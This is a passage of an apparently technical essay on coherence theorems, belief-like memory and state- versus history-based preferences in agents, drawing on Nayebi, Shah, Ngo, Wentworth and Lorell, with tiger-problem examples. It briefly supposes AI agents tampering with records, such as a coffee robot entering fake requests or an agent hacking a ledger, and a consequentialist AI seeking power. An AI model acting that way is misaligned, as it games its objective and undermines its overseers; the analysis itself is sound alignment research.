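The theorem also lets us infer a bound on $q$ from the agent's results, without looking inside the agent. If its average regret is 0.05, then $q$ can be at most about 0.12 for bets this confident.

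Some memories that look like moods may also turn out to be beliefs. Suppose a prankster sometimes rewires the room so that growls come from the wrong side. An agent that has noticed this will respond differently to every growl from then on, and an observer might think that its tastes have changed. Nayebi proves that when hidden conditions like this reverse confident bets, an agent with low regret must track them. Nayebi compares this memory, only in its function, to the internal states that neuroscientists study in connection with emotion.

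### What the bets don't require

An agent can have zero regret on these bets without knowing how likely anything is. Nayebi proves this in Proposition 1 with an example that amounts to a coin under a cup. Whatever the agent does, the cup comes off at the next step, and the agent sees the same side of the coin from then on. Heads has probability 0.6 in one world and 0.9 in another. In both worlds, the agent should bet yes if an unbroken run of heads would count as a success, and no otherwise. Because the best bets are the same in both worlds, an evaluator who sees only the bets can't recover the predictive state, which is the list of success probabilities for all the tests.

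The tiger agent needs more than this, because it should open a door only when it is sure enough that the door is safe. If it only made simple bets on where the tiger is, it would not need to distinguish a probability of 0.85 from one of 0.97.

Nayebi's solution is to ask about the same event many times at different thresholds. The agent now chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery that wins with a known probability $\lambda$. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent that acts optimally will bet on heads over six of them if heads has probability 0.6, and over nine if it has probability 0.9. The fraction of lotteries it turns down is therefore an estimate of the probability. With $K$ thresholds and average regret $\bar{\delta}$, Nayebi's Theorem 3 bounds the mean squared error of this estimate by

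$$2\bar{\delta} + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With ten thresholds and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises the bound to 0.15, so the guarantee is tight only for agents with very low regret. The agent's choices depend on its history only through its memory, so if the evaluator can recover the probabilities from those choices, the memory must contain them.

Nothing in these theorems forces an agent to remember distinctions that the tasks never test. Good decisions may need much less than a belief about the whole hidden state. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, study a choice between two actions, each of which moves an object to an uncertain point on a plane. The cost is the squared distance from that point to a goal $g$. Given history $h$, the difference in expected cost between the actions is

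$$\kappa(h) - 2\, g \cdot d(h),$$

where $d(h)$ is the difference between the two average endpoints and $\kappa(h)$ is the difference between their average squared distances from the origin. An agent that remembers these three numbers can choose correctly for every goal, however complicated the hidden state is.

Whether the tasks are about hidden states or observations also matters. *General agents contain world models* (2025) showed that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals in a fully observed world, one can reconstruct the world's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Cifuentes extended this result to worlds with hidden states, including worlds where every state looks the same. But the goals in that proof refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The optimal agent in the proof makes one informed choice and then moves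 at random, which requires knowledge of the world but almost no memory. Cifuentes points out that if the goals are only about observations, an optimal agent need not know the hidden world at all.

An agent's memory is "belief-like" if it supports the predictions that the agent's tasks require. Such memory may contain the whole belief or a small part of it.

### Training an agent with memory

Nayebi's theorems assume an agent that already performs well. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why training might produce such an agent. They consider a system with memory, such as a recurrent neural network, that trains on many tasks drawn from a distribution. The system can learn which task it faces only from what it observes. This is called meta-learning because the system learns how to learn about each new task.

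Their simplest example is a coin with an unknown bias. In each training episode, the trainer draws a bias at random, with all values equally likely, and the network predicts a series of tosses. The episodes that start with heads, heads, tails include more coins biased toward heads than toward tails, because coins biased toward heads produce this sequence more often. The next toss is heads in 3/5 of these episodes, which matches the probability given by Bayes' rule. The network minimizes its average loss by predicting 3/5, so it can learn the Bayesian answer without explicitly applying Bayes' rule.

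In general, let $\theta$ be the hidden task and $x_{<t}$ the observations so far. The prediction that minimizes the expected loss is

$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}).$$

This weights each task's prediction by the probability of that task given the evidence. To make such predictions, the network has to keep a sufficient statistic in memory, meaning a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. For the coin, the counts of heads and tails are enough.

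The same reasoning applies to actions. An agent trained only on rewards can learn the average reward for opening the right door across all tiger episodes that start with two growls from the left. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the best policy for the training objective is Bayes-optimal, meaning it maximizes expected reward given the distribution of tasks and everything the agent has observed.

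This is a result about the optimum, and training may not reach it. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that it does "a very strong assumption", because the outcome depends on the network's capacity and the optimizer, among other things. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, knew of no theorem that guarantees it, though they report that networks often come close in practice. (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on trained networks, which a later section discusses.)

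### From memory to preferences

The main objection is that even if a competent agent's memory contains the belief, or as much of it as the agent needs, the memory may also contain other things, and the agent may act on them.

An agent that remembers its entire history never merges two histories, so $q$ is zero and Theorem 5 doesn't limit what it does with the rest of its memory. The coffee robot, which earns a reward only for coffee that someone has asked for, needs good beliefs about where it is to find its way around the building. It could win every bet about its surroundings as often as possible and still have a history-based preference, because the bets measure how well an agent predicts when an evaluator asks it to, and the robot's other choices can serve any preference.

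*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* rules out extra memory by explicitly assuming that the agent stores only what it needs. Nayebi proves that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tasks must have equivalent memories, but only if neither makes distinctions beyond those the confident bets require. Training doesn't guarantee such a minimal memory. Ortega and colleagues note that their objective doesn't enforce one, that trained networks often don't have one, and that different training runs can produce different memory structures. A network might therefore remember whether heads or tails came first, although only the totals matter for prediction.

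Their theory doesn't assume state-based rewards either, since the reward in their decision problem can depend on the entire past. With the coffee robot's reward, an optimal agent remembers requests, and its policy is just as Bayes-optimal as the tiger agent's.

None of these authors draws a conclusion about whether agents have state-based or history-based preferences. *General agents contain world models* cautions that its theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model but not how the agent uses that model. The view under discussion adds the step from belief-like memory to state-based preferences, and that step needs its own support.

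A defender can argue that if memory is scarce, an agent has a reason to drop whatever doesn't help it predict or earn rewards. This makes complex history-based preferences less likely, but it doesn't rule out simple ones, since the coffee robot needs only one extra bit to remember whether a request is outstanding.

Good performance on tasks with state-based rewards is stronger evidence. The tiger agent that opens the door opposite the first growl loses no expected reward by this habit when the rules force it to open a door at even odds. If it could listen instead, the habit would lose it 44 units of expected reward, so it couldn't act on the habit often and still score well. A high score therefore shows that the agent rarely gives up much reward because of a concern with the past. It doesn't show that the agent has no such concern, or what it would do on a task with different rewards.

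The defender could also count the outstanding request as part of the hidden state, which would make the robot's memory evidence about the present. But if the same reply works for any agent, we learn nothing about an agent by calling its preferences state-based.

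## The view that putting memory in the state makes the classification empty

The coffee robot's preferences become state-based once the state records whether a request is outstanding. A modeler can do the same for any agent, because every preference is state-based if the state records everything that has happened so far. On this view, an agent's classification depends only on how the modeler defines the state, not on the agent.

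### Every policy maximizes some utility

The AI researcher Rohin Shah makes the point with a short construction. Take any policy that picks a definite action after each history $h$, and define

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The policy earns 1 at every step, and any other policy earns 0 whenever it acts differently. So the policy maximizes total utility, and if we treat each history as a state, $U$ is an ordinary reward function.

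The policy doesn't have to be sensible. In the tiger problem, an agent that listens once and then opens the door the growl came from has an expected reward of −83.5 for opening it, but it gets a perfect score under $U$. If an agent randomizes, we can assign 1 to every action it might take. Its policy is then optimal, but so is any other policy that picks from the same actions.

The construction can fail if the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts. Suppose the tiger problem allows at most ten actions, and a policy opens the left door immediately. A policy also specifies what the agent would do after histories it never reaches, and this one would keep listening after any history that began with listening. Following the policy earns 1 and ends the episode. Listening first earns 0, but the agent can then listen nine more times and earn 1 each time. An agent that maximized $U$ would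 therefore listen first instead of following the policy that $U$ was meant to explain.

A commenter on Shah's essay proposed giving the agent nothing at every step after it deviates. Listening first then earns 0 in total, so opening the door is best. Shah agreed, and explained that the original version assumed a process that never ends, where either construction works. But with this change, every action after a deviation is worth zero, so the utility function no longer ranks what the policy would have done from there above the alternatives.

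*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses an earlier version of the construction for a different purpose. The paper proposes training agents on a reward function learned from users' feedback, and the construction is meant to show that a suitable reward function exists. It defines $H$ as the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its users intend, and rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in $H$. This version already includes the repair, because a history that contains a misstep stays outside $H$ whatever the agent does next.

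Leike and colleagues call this reward function trivial, then ask whether a model could represent it or learn it from a reasonable amount of data. Shah's $U$ has a similar limitation. To compute $U(h, a)$, we must already know what the policy does after $h$, so $U$ can't help us predict the agent's next action.

Shah argued against the claim that capable agents must pursue goals because they must be coherent. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes Shah's argument in two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. We therefore can't infer that an agent has goals from the fact that its behavior maximizes some utility function, since this is true even of a robot that only twitches. The comment accepts this reasoning but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Shah does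 expect people to build goal-directed agents, but bases this on facts about people and how they build AI, which coherence theorems don't provide.

### The traveler who never quite returns

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* asks what coherence means for an agent we observe over time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to preferences at a single moment over mutually exclusive outcomes. A claim about a series of real choices needs another definition of coherence, and Ngo considers two.

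Under the first, outcomes are world-states, snapshots of the whole universe at an instant. Behavior is coherent if one value function $V$ explains every choice. The value of a state is a fixed amount for being in it, plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. A coherent agent can use the past only as evidence about its present or future states, as the tiger agent does.

Under the second, outcomes are world-trajectories, which are ways the universe could go from beginning to end. No observed choices can be incoherent in this sense, because some utility function always ranks the trajectories containing those choices above all others.

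The traveler who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, Berkeley and back shows the difference. Treat each city as a state, labeled by $F$, $J$ or $B$ for the last word of San Francisco, the last word of San Jose and Berkeley, and let a dollar be worth one unit of value. If the traveler could have stayed put for free each time, their choices imply

$$V(J) - 50 \ge V(F), \qquad V(B) - 50 \ge V(J), \qquad V(F) - 50 \ge V(B).$$

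Adding these inequalities gives $-150 \ge 0$, so no value function over these three states explains the trip, though a utility function over trajectories can. Shah and Ngo were answering a coherence argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who uses such a trip as an example of incoherence. Ngo infers from this example that Yudkowsky did not have trajectories in mind.

However, the traveler does not really return to $F$. They are slightly older and perhaps sunburned, the sun has moved, and they remember the trip. If we number the states by how many choices the traveler has made, the inequalities become

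$$V(J_1) - 50 \ge V(F_1), \qquad V(B_2) - 50 \ge V(J_2), \qquad V(F_3) - 50 \ge V(B_3).$$

No state appears twice, so these can't contradict each other. If world-states include every detail, the first definition excludes no more behavior than the second.

We usually ignore such details. Ngo's example is a person who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later. We would take this as a sign of inconsistent preferences, even though only the second offer lets the person have an ice cream and remember refusing one. But no coherence theorem rules out caring about that difference.

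One possible fix is to describe states only in terms of features that matter to people, but people also care about things that extend over time. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. The musician's memory is the same whether the belief is true or false, so adding an agent's memory to the state is not always enough to represent a preference about its history.

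Ngo also considers the objection that the laws of physics seem to be reversible, in which case the present state of the universe does contain its whole past. Ngo replies that our expectations about advanced AI shouldn't depend on such low-level physics. And if the objection worked, preferences over world-states would have all the same problems as preferences over trajectories.

Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behavior and instead talk about "goal-directedness", which is openly subjective. In a later note, Ngo is no longer confident that the two definitions are useful, but still broadly agrees with the argument.

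### Trips that gather information

Ngo explains in a footnote why the state has to include memory. The state of a POMDP usually leaves out the agent's memories. An agent might go from a state it knows is good to one it knows is bad, and then back, in order to learn something. This looks incoherent if the state leaves out what the agent learned.

For example, suppose a $300 prize is equally likely to be in either of two lockers in San Francisco, and the traveler may open only one. A clerk in San Jose knows which locker has the prize. Guessing is worth $150 on average. A round trip to ask the clerk costs $100 but makes the prize certain, so it is worth $200. Yet anyone who recorded only the traveler's city would see them pay $100 to end up where they started.

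Ngo notes that a belief MDP would also solve this problem. The traveler leaves San Francisco with a belief of 0.5 for each locker and comes back certain about one of them, which is a different state. Ngo still prefers a POMDP with the memories in its state, because a belief MDP makes the agent seem more "Cartesian", as if its mind were outside the world. In a POMDP, for instance, it makes more sense to ask what happens after the agent dies, since the states of a belief MDP are the agent's own beliefs and a dead agent has none.

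This leaves a dilemma. Without memory in the state, sensible exploration looks incoherent. With a full record of the past in the state, the agent never faces the same choice twice, so nothing it does can look incoherent. (Ngo allows that an agent that loses its memory might be an exception.)

### Dreier on finely described outcomes

Shah later found, and acknowledged, that the philosopher Dreier had already presented basically all the technical content of Shah's argument in *Rational Preference* (1996). Dreier considers a person who chooses X over Y, later Y over Z, and later still Z over X. We can't say that these choices are intransitive, because the Y in the first choice and the Y in the second are available at different times and may differ in other ways, so they may not be the same alternative.

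We can also distinguish alternatives by what else was on offer. The job candidate from the first section prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the candidate cares about which contract they turn down, "C instead of A" is a different outcome from "C instead of B". The three preferences then involve six outcomes, each appearing in only one comparison, so there is no cycle.

Dreier warns that describing outcomes this finely could make the axioms trivial. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović examines the same technique as a way to defend transitivity and other requirements against counterexamples. He credits John Broome with pointing out that it can make the requirements vacuous.

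Dreier's solution, as Shah summarizes it, is to ask people whether they were drawing these distinctions. A traveler who admits to caring only about their final city has inconsistent preferences, but one who wanted to see the other cities does not. The second case is very common. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an airline can't claim to have money-pumped someone who flies to Paris and back.

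### A belief is not a full memory

The argument shows that we can't learn about an agent from coherence alone, because coherence excludes no behavior if outcomes can be any histories. But putting beliefs in the state is much less permissive than putting in a full record of the past. The two are easy to confuse because both involve memory.

Suppose the traveler learns that the prize is in the left locker and returns to San Francisco. Before opening the locker, they make another round trip to San Jose, although they have nothing more to learn there. A full record distinguishes the second return from the first, so some utility function makes the extra trip worth $100. In a belief MDP where the hidden state is the city and the prize's location, the traveler returns to exactly the same belief both times. If only states have value, as in Ngo's first definition, the inequalities for the extra trip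 add up to $-100 \ge 0$. The belief MDP excuses the trip that gathered information and not the one that gathered none. (A later section discusses whether such trips count as exploitation.)

If we also let the agent value actions, it might simply enjoy the train. But even if we allow any reward over beliefs and actions, the belief MDP can't make every behavior strictly best. For example, the tiger agent that opens the door opposite the first growl, even when the second growl cancels it out, opens different doors after two histories that lead to the same belief. Shah's $U$ makes this behavior strictly better than any alternative, but no reward over beliefs and actions can, because if opening the left door is best after one history, it is also best after the other. Such a reward can at most make the agent indifferent between the doors.

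A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so we have to ask whether some reward makes the agent's policy strictly best. A later section gives an exact test for belief-based policies. Requiring actions to depend only on beliefs excludes almost all rules for what to do after ten growls. There are 1,024 possible histories, and $3^{1024}$ rules that assign one of the three actions to each, a number with 489 digits. Only $3^{11}$ of these rules, or 177,147, give the same action whenever the belief is the same.

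This restriction depends on fixing the set of hidden states in advance. A modeler who has watched the agent could add "which growl came first" to the hidden state, and the two histories would then lead to different beliefs. But the order of the growls doesn't help predict where the tiger is or what the agent will hear next. The only reason to add it would be to fit the agent's choices.

Ngo could reply that the agent's memory is a physical part of the universe, so a complete snapshot includes the order of the growls whether or not it predicts anything. That is true, and no coherence theorem requires us to leave it out. But then the classification is empty because the snapshots include so much, not because the agent has beliefs. Ngo defends distinguishing between memories by arguing that even a few bits of information from exploration can be very valuable. This is a good reason to distinguish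 between states in which the agent knows different things, but not between two orders of growls that provide the same evidence.

### Knowing more than the behavior

A utility function can fit an agent's behavior without describing the agent's actual preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accepts that any behavior is consistent with coherence, but argues that an agent with preferences may be under some pressure to become more coherent. Suppose a creature is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it becomes more coherent, it will probably come to value a red ball at about twelve blue ones, rather than to want the exact sequence of trades it has already made. AI Impacts presents this as plausible but unproven, and can't say how strong the pressure is. Still, if we know something about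 what an agent originally wanted, we have a reason to doubt the more contrived utility functions that fit its behavior.

It also helps to know what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Shah concedes that if we know a system's full counterfactual behavior, the claim that it maximizes expected utility is no longer vacuous. Suppose that at noon we offer a traveler itineraries X and Y, and they choose X. If we had offered Y and Z instead, they would have chosen Y, and if we had offered Z and X, they would have chosen Z. These are three versions of the same moment, so the traveler's age and memories of earlier trips are the same in each and can't explain the cycle. We could explain it only by supposing that the traveler cares about which itinerary they turn down. Shah's $U$ can still accommodate this if the history includes the offer.

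Shah doesn't think this concession saves the general argument from coherence to dangerous AI. That argument assumes only that a system is intelligent or coherent, and we can't infer from this what the system would do in other circumstances. But Shah agrees that when we study a particular system, it is often obvious which resources it needs to use efficiently, and that we can then learn something about it from coherence theorems. The next section considers the view that we should fix the outcomes from the start, including a theorem about agents that care only about final states.

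## The view that a fixed set of outcomes restores the content

Shah's construction works because it lets us choose the outcomes after seeing the behavior. If we have to name the outcomes first, an agent can behave in a way that maximizes no utility function over them. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Shah was answering, argues this way about pizza toppings. With three toppings, there are eight ways to have a strict preference within each pair. Six of them are consistent rankings, and the essay does not favor any of these over the others. The other two are circular, and an agent with either will pay to end up where it started. But the argument rules out these two patterns only if a mushroom pizza counts as the same outcome every time someone offers it.

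### A theorem about final states

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) applies the idea to an agent that acts over time. The agent is in a deterministic MDP, so it sees the whole state, and the current state and its action determine the next state. It acts until a final time $T$, and its only reward is the value $u(s)$ of the state at $T$. Its choices can depend only on the time and the current state.

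If we know $u$, we can work backward from the end, as in the proof for belief MDPs:

$$V_T(s) = u(s), \qquad V_t(s) = \max_{s' \text{ reachable from } s} V_{t+1}(s').$$

A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value.

Wentworth and Lorell then work in reverse and ask which values $u$ would make a given policy optimal. Suppose that from one state the agent ends up in $x$ when it could have reached $y$. If the policy is optimal, $u(x) \ge u(y)$. If from another state the agent ends up in $y$ when it could have reached $x$, then $u(y) \ge u(x)$ as well, so the two must have the same value. Longer cycles have the same effect. If the agent picks $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$, all three must have the same value.

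If these cycles connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only if every final state is equally good. Every other policy is then optimal too, so the values explain nothing about the agent. Otherwise, the cycles divide the final states into groups of equally good states, and the agent's choices never rank these groups in a circle. We can therefore number the groups from worst to best and use the numbers as values, which makes the policy optimal. So the theorem identifies exactly the policies that are optimal only when all final states have equal value.

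Wentworth and Lorell's example is an agent that can move from any state to any other at every step, but always stays where it is. Say the states are a red, a blue and a green room. An agent that starts in the red room stays there, so red must be at least as good as blue and green. The same reasoning applies to the blue and green rooms, so all three must be equally good.

We can conclude this only if we know what the agent does from every room. If we saw it only in the red room, we could suppose it likes red best. The theorem therefore relies on the kind of counterfactual knowledge that, as Shah conceded, keeps the claim of utility maximization from being vacuous.

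How we treat ties also matters. With one move left, there are 27 policies for three rooms, since the agent can choose any of three destinations from each room. Only the six policies that send the three starting rooms to three different destinations require all the rooms to be equally good. With ten rooms, the proportion falls to about 1 in 2,756. Most policies require only that some of the rooms tie for best. For example, an agent that ends in red or blue, depending on where it starts, but never in green may value red and blue equally and green less. But if we require the policy to be strictly better than every alternative, only three of the 27 qualify, one for each favorite room.

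### Why earlier rewards must be zero

An agent that always stays put might just dislike moving. A reward of −1 for each move would explain its behavior, whatever room it starts in.

If we can choose the earlier rewards freely, we can make any policy optimal. Suppose the final values range from 0 to 10. We can give the agent a reward of 11 whenever it follows the policy and nothing when it departs from it. Each departure then loses the agent 11 in reward and can improve the final value by at most 10.

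These rewards depend only on the time, the current state and the action, so a policy that fails Wentworth and Lorell's test may still come from a state-based preference. The agent that dislikes moving is an example. The test checks for a narrower kind of preference, one purely about where things end up.

Wentworth and Lorell expect that, well beyond their toy model, coherence has content when an agent steers something distant in time. They compare this to an electric field. We can produce any field by arranging charges, but the field must obey much stricter equations in a region without charges. Similarly, an agent's goals can justify any behavior at the moments they are directly about, but much less at the moments in between. In the comments, Wentworth says that the theorem extends from rewards at the end to rewards at a few scattered times, provided there are long stretches without any.

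If an agent fails the test, we can still describe it as maximizing some utility, but Wentworth and Lorell infer that short-range objectives must dominate. They also point out that the theorem doesn't involve trades or adversaries, so it holds whether or not anyone would try to exploit the agent.

The result extends to policies that are only approximately optimal. If an agent always gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best available final value, then an inconsistent choice between $x$ and $y$ implies that their values differ by at most $\varepsilon$. For the agent that stays put, the values of all the rooms must be within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The errors can add up when the comparison is indirect. If $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $y$, and $y$ within $\varepsilon$ of $z$, then $x$ and $z$ may differ by as much as $2\varepsilon$. A long chain of near-ties may therefore put only a loose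 bound on the difference in value between the states at its two ends.

### Paths that never meet

Steven Byrnes, who wrote *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, pointed out in the comments that the theorem is also trivial if the agent always starts in the same state and the graph of states is a tree, so that paths branch but never rejoin. Only one path then leads to each final state. Whatever path the agent takes is therefore the best way to reach the state where it ends, and we can say that the agent wanted to end up there.

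We can even explain what the agent would have done at every other point in the tree by giving each final state a utility of minus the number of times the path to it departs from the policy. From any state, following the policy adds no departures, so it leads to the best final state still available. This is much like Shah's construction, except that all the utility comes at the end. It is possible because each final state in a tree identifies the whole path that led to it.

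Another commenter gave an example with two doors. A visitor can enter a building by the front door or the side door, and from either one can go on to Prize Room A or Prize Room B. If only the final room matters, no coherent visitor goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door, unless the rooms are equally good. If the state includes the history, these choices can be consistent, because "A by the front door" and "A by the side door" are different final states. Suppose that A is worth 2 more than B, that going straight ahead adds 3 to a history's value, and that going straight leads from the front door to A and from the side door to B. The visitor should then go to A from the front door, where A is ahead by 5, and to B from the side door, where B is ahead by 1. Wentworth agreed with this analysis.

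The theorem has content only if different paths can lead to the same state. Whether they do in the real world depends on how finely we describe it. Byrnes considers a person who prefers never to use their pinky finger. If the laws of physics preserve all information, this preference is technically equivalent to an absurdly complicated one about air molecules on January 1, 2050. Byrnes dismisses this as an irrelevant technicality, because many different paths lead to the same state as far as anyone can measure.

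Byrnes's next example distinguishes the two kinds of preference better. Suppose an agent cares about what a ledger of past events will contain on January 1, 2050. It could do whatever it likes for 25 years and then hack the ledger to change it. But if nobody can tamper with the ledger, Byrnes thinks we should stop calling this a preference about the distant future. The ledger is then just a way of building an agent with preferences about its whole trajectory.

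In the case of the coffee robot, suppose the building has a computer that records outstanding requests. If the robot would enter a fake request and then deliver coffee that nobody wants, it cares about the record. If it wouldn't, even when doing so would be easy and undetected, it probably cares about whether someone really asked. A modeler who adds "request outstanding" to the state, and lets only a real request change it, has built the ledger that nobody can tamper with. This makes the preference state-based in the model, but we haven't learned which of the two robots we have.

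### When the agent can't see the state

Wentworth accepted Byrnes's condition as technically correct, but replied that the theorem doesn't apply at the level of low-level physics anyway. No real agent observes every molecule, so a model at that level of detail has to be a POMDP.

This reply is limited because the theorem doesn't cover POMDPs. Wentworth and Lorell say that random transitions would be easy to add, but that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof". The proof assigns one value, $V_t(s)$, to each state at each time. If the state is hidden, what an agent can achieve also depends on what it knows, as in the tiger problem.

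Inconsistent choices are also no longer evidence of inconsistent preferences, as with the traveler who paid to ask the clerk about the lockers. If a sign on the street shows which of the two rooms has the prize that day, a visitor who has read it will go from the front door to A on some days and B on others.

Wentworth and Lorell mention two further complications. First, an agent can use the world to store information. Their agent has no memory except the state, so in a world it can't fully see, it might prop open the door of a room it has already searched. It would then value the open door as a record of that search. They suggest that deriving a Bayesian agent would probably require giving it a separate memory of earlier states. Second, we would like to infer both the agent's probabilities and its values from its behavior. If a visitor without a sign to read always picks A, they may like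 A's prize better, or they may just think A is more likely to have a prize.

We therefore can't yet use the two-door theorem to tell whether an agent that acts on its memory cares about the past. In the next section, we examine how much of the theorem we can recover by using beliefs in place of states.

### Why would an agent care about distant outcomes?

Fixing the outcomes gives coherence some content, but it doesn't show that real agents have preferences over those outcomes. Wentworth and Lorell say that people who object that any system maximizes some utility usually don't understand what coherence is about. They make an exception for Shah, who they say knew the objection was misleading in isolation and was using it to make a different point. A commenter on Shah's 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, suggested considering only utility functions over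 states of the world. Shah replied that we first need a reason to think an AI system would have such preferences.

In a comment written years after the essay appeared, Yudkowsky argued that reinforcement learning, in almost any environment that grades later outcomes, would "crush out" preferences for histories that contain circular trades, because agents that run in circles get worse grades. Someone could defend an agent that falls for a money pump by supposing that it has an enormous preference of this kind. Evolution also removes such preferences from organisms, which is why most of their daily behavior looks as if they have ranked desires. On this account, Shah's objection does not address the original argument.

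Byrnes replied that the argument has two parts. The first, which still needs a justification, is that outcomes are what matter to the agent. The second is that a highly competent agent of this kind will pursue dangerous intermediate goals, such as gaining power. Byrnes took Shah's point to be that the second part isn't enough, since an agent could want to act at random without planning, and could satisfy this desire perfectly without pursuing such goals. Yudkowsky's claim about training is a legitimate way to justify the first part. Byrnes agreed that developers already train AI systems to care about outcomes, especially when they reward models for results that a program can check. But the claim is a prediction about how people will build AI, and no coherence theorem implies it.

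In *Foom and Doom 2*, Byrnes describes a "pure consequentialist", roughly an agent that cares only about future outcomes, as a strong default for superintelligent AI unless someone invents new techniques. Byrnes also thinks this expectation underlies Yudkowsky's view that such an AI will act like a utility maximizer. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky never says all of an AI's preferences will be about future outcomes, and might well accept a mixture. The difference matters because a mixed agent might, for example, want to get out of debt eventually but also to act honestly at every step, and the theorem would not apply to its choices whenever honesty was at stake.

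Yudkowsky is right that training works against preferences that lower an agent's score. It has much less effect on preferences that don't lower the score, such as the tiger agent's habit of breaking ties by the first growl. A grader can also check intermediate steps, for instance by penalizing a robot that breaks a door to save time, so that training rewards more than the final state.

Byrnes gave the example of a pretend stock market in a high school class where none of the students care about finishing with lots of fake money, but all enjoy making the prices match their favorite funny numbers. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody bothered to take. Another commenter answered that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to players whose methods were coherent, even if nobody cared about coherence. That happens because a player needs money to keep trading.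 The score has a similar role in training. It determines which behavior survives, so training favors coherence about whatever the score measures.

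## When a history-conditioned policy is a function of belief

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about final states doesn't cover agents that can't observe the state. But an agent with a model of its world always knows its own belief, so we can try the same reasoning with values assigned to beliefs instead of states.

We first need to know which policies use the history only through the belief. For such a policy, there is a function $f_t$ for each number of observations $t$ such that

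$$\pi(a \mid h) = f_t(a \mid b_h)$$

for every history $h$ of that length. These functions exist if and only if the policy acts alike after all equal-belief histories. If they exist, two equal-belief histories put the same belief into the same function, so the action probabilities are the same. Conversely, if the policy acts alike after all equal-belief histories, we can define $f_t$ at each belief as whatever the policy does after any history that leads there, since it doesn't matter which one we pick.

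To show that a policy is not belief-based, we need only find two histories that lead to the same belief but after which the policy acts differently. If we want to draw conclusions about rewards, the agent must be able to reach both histories by following the policy, because what it would do after a history that never happens doesn't affect its expected reward.

### Two growls in a row

Suppose the tiger agent listens until two growls in a row come from the same side, then opens the opposite door. In the version with no deadline that ends when a door opens, this policy's expected total reward is about 2.3 under the original rewards, compared with 5.2 for the best policy.

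The agent always listens after the first growl. The second growl matches the first 74.5% of the time, and the agent then opens a door. Otherwise it listens again, and there are four possible histories after the third growl:

| Growls | Probability | Belief that the tiger is on the left | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, left | 6.4% | 0.85 | Listens |
| Right, left, left | 6.4% | 0.85 | Opens the right door |
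| Right, left, right | 6.4% | 0.15 | Listens |
| Left, right, right | 6.4% | 0.15 | Opens the left door |

The agent listens after hearing growls in the order left-right-left, but opens a door after right-left-left. Both histories contain one more growl from the left than from the right, so both lead to a belief of 0.85 at the same time step. No function of belief and time can reproduce this rule, because it would have to treat the two histories the same way.

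The rule behaves like a belief-based policy after an even number of growls, because any agent still playing then has a lead of either zero, where it listens, or two, where it opens. The conflict recurs at the fifth growl, the seventh, and so on.

We can still describe the rule inside the belief MDP if we let the policy depend on earlier beliefs, as Reisinger and Tam do. The agent's beliefs go 0.85, 0.5, 0.85 after left-right-left and 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 after right-left-left, so a policy that depends on the whole sequence can treat the two histories differently. The test is stricter because it requires the current belief alone to be enough.

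### What the rule implies about rewards

For any state-based reward, the value of an action depends on the history only through the belief, as we saw in the proof of the equivalence theorem. Let $Q_3(0.85, a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ after three growls with a belief of 0.85, and acting as well as possible afterward. If the rule is optimal, the agent's choice after left-right-left implies

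$$Q_3(0.85, \text{listen}) \ge Q_3(0.85, \text{open right}),$$

and its choice after right-left-left implies the reverse. So the rule is optimal for a state-based reward only if listening and opening the right door tie at that belief.

The two-in-a-row rule is optimal only for particular state-based rewards. With rewards of −1 for listening and 10 for the safe door, the reward for opening the tiger's door has to be about −4.06. At a belief of 0.85, opening a door and listening are then both worth 7.89. The rule is optimal, but so are opening a door after the first growl and waiting for a lead of two. With a larger penalty, the agent should always listen at 0.85, and with a smaller one, it should always open a door there, even after the first growl. No state-based reward makes the rule strictly better than every alternative.

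This restores part of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, in which inconsistent choices between two final states imply that the states are equally good. When values are assigned to beliefs instead of states, inconsistent choices between listening and opening at the same belief imply that the two actions are equally good there.

The new result is less demanding in one way, because it doesn't assume that the agent earns nothing before the end. We compare two choices at the same belief and the same time, so the agent expects to earn the same amount by listening after either history.

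The equal-belief test recovers only part of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which identified exactly which policies some nontrivial reward can explain. Passing the test shows only that some reward over beliefs can explain the policy. If the policy never randomizes and the problem has finitely many steps, we can construct such a reward by working backward from the last step. At each belief, we reward the policy's action enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain by doing something else, which makes the policy strictly best. However, this reward may not come from any preference over hidden states, because the expected value of a state-based reward is linear in the belief.

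### When the tiger moves

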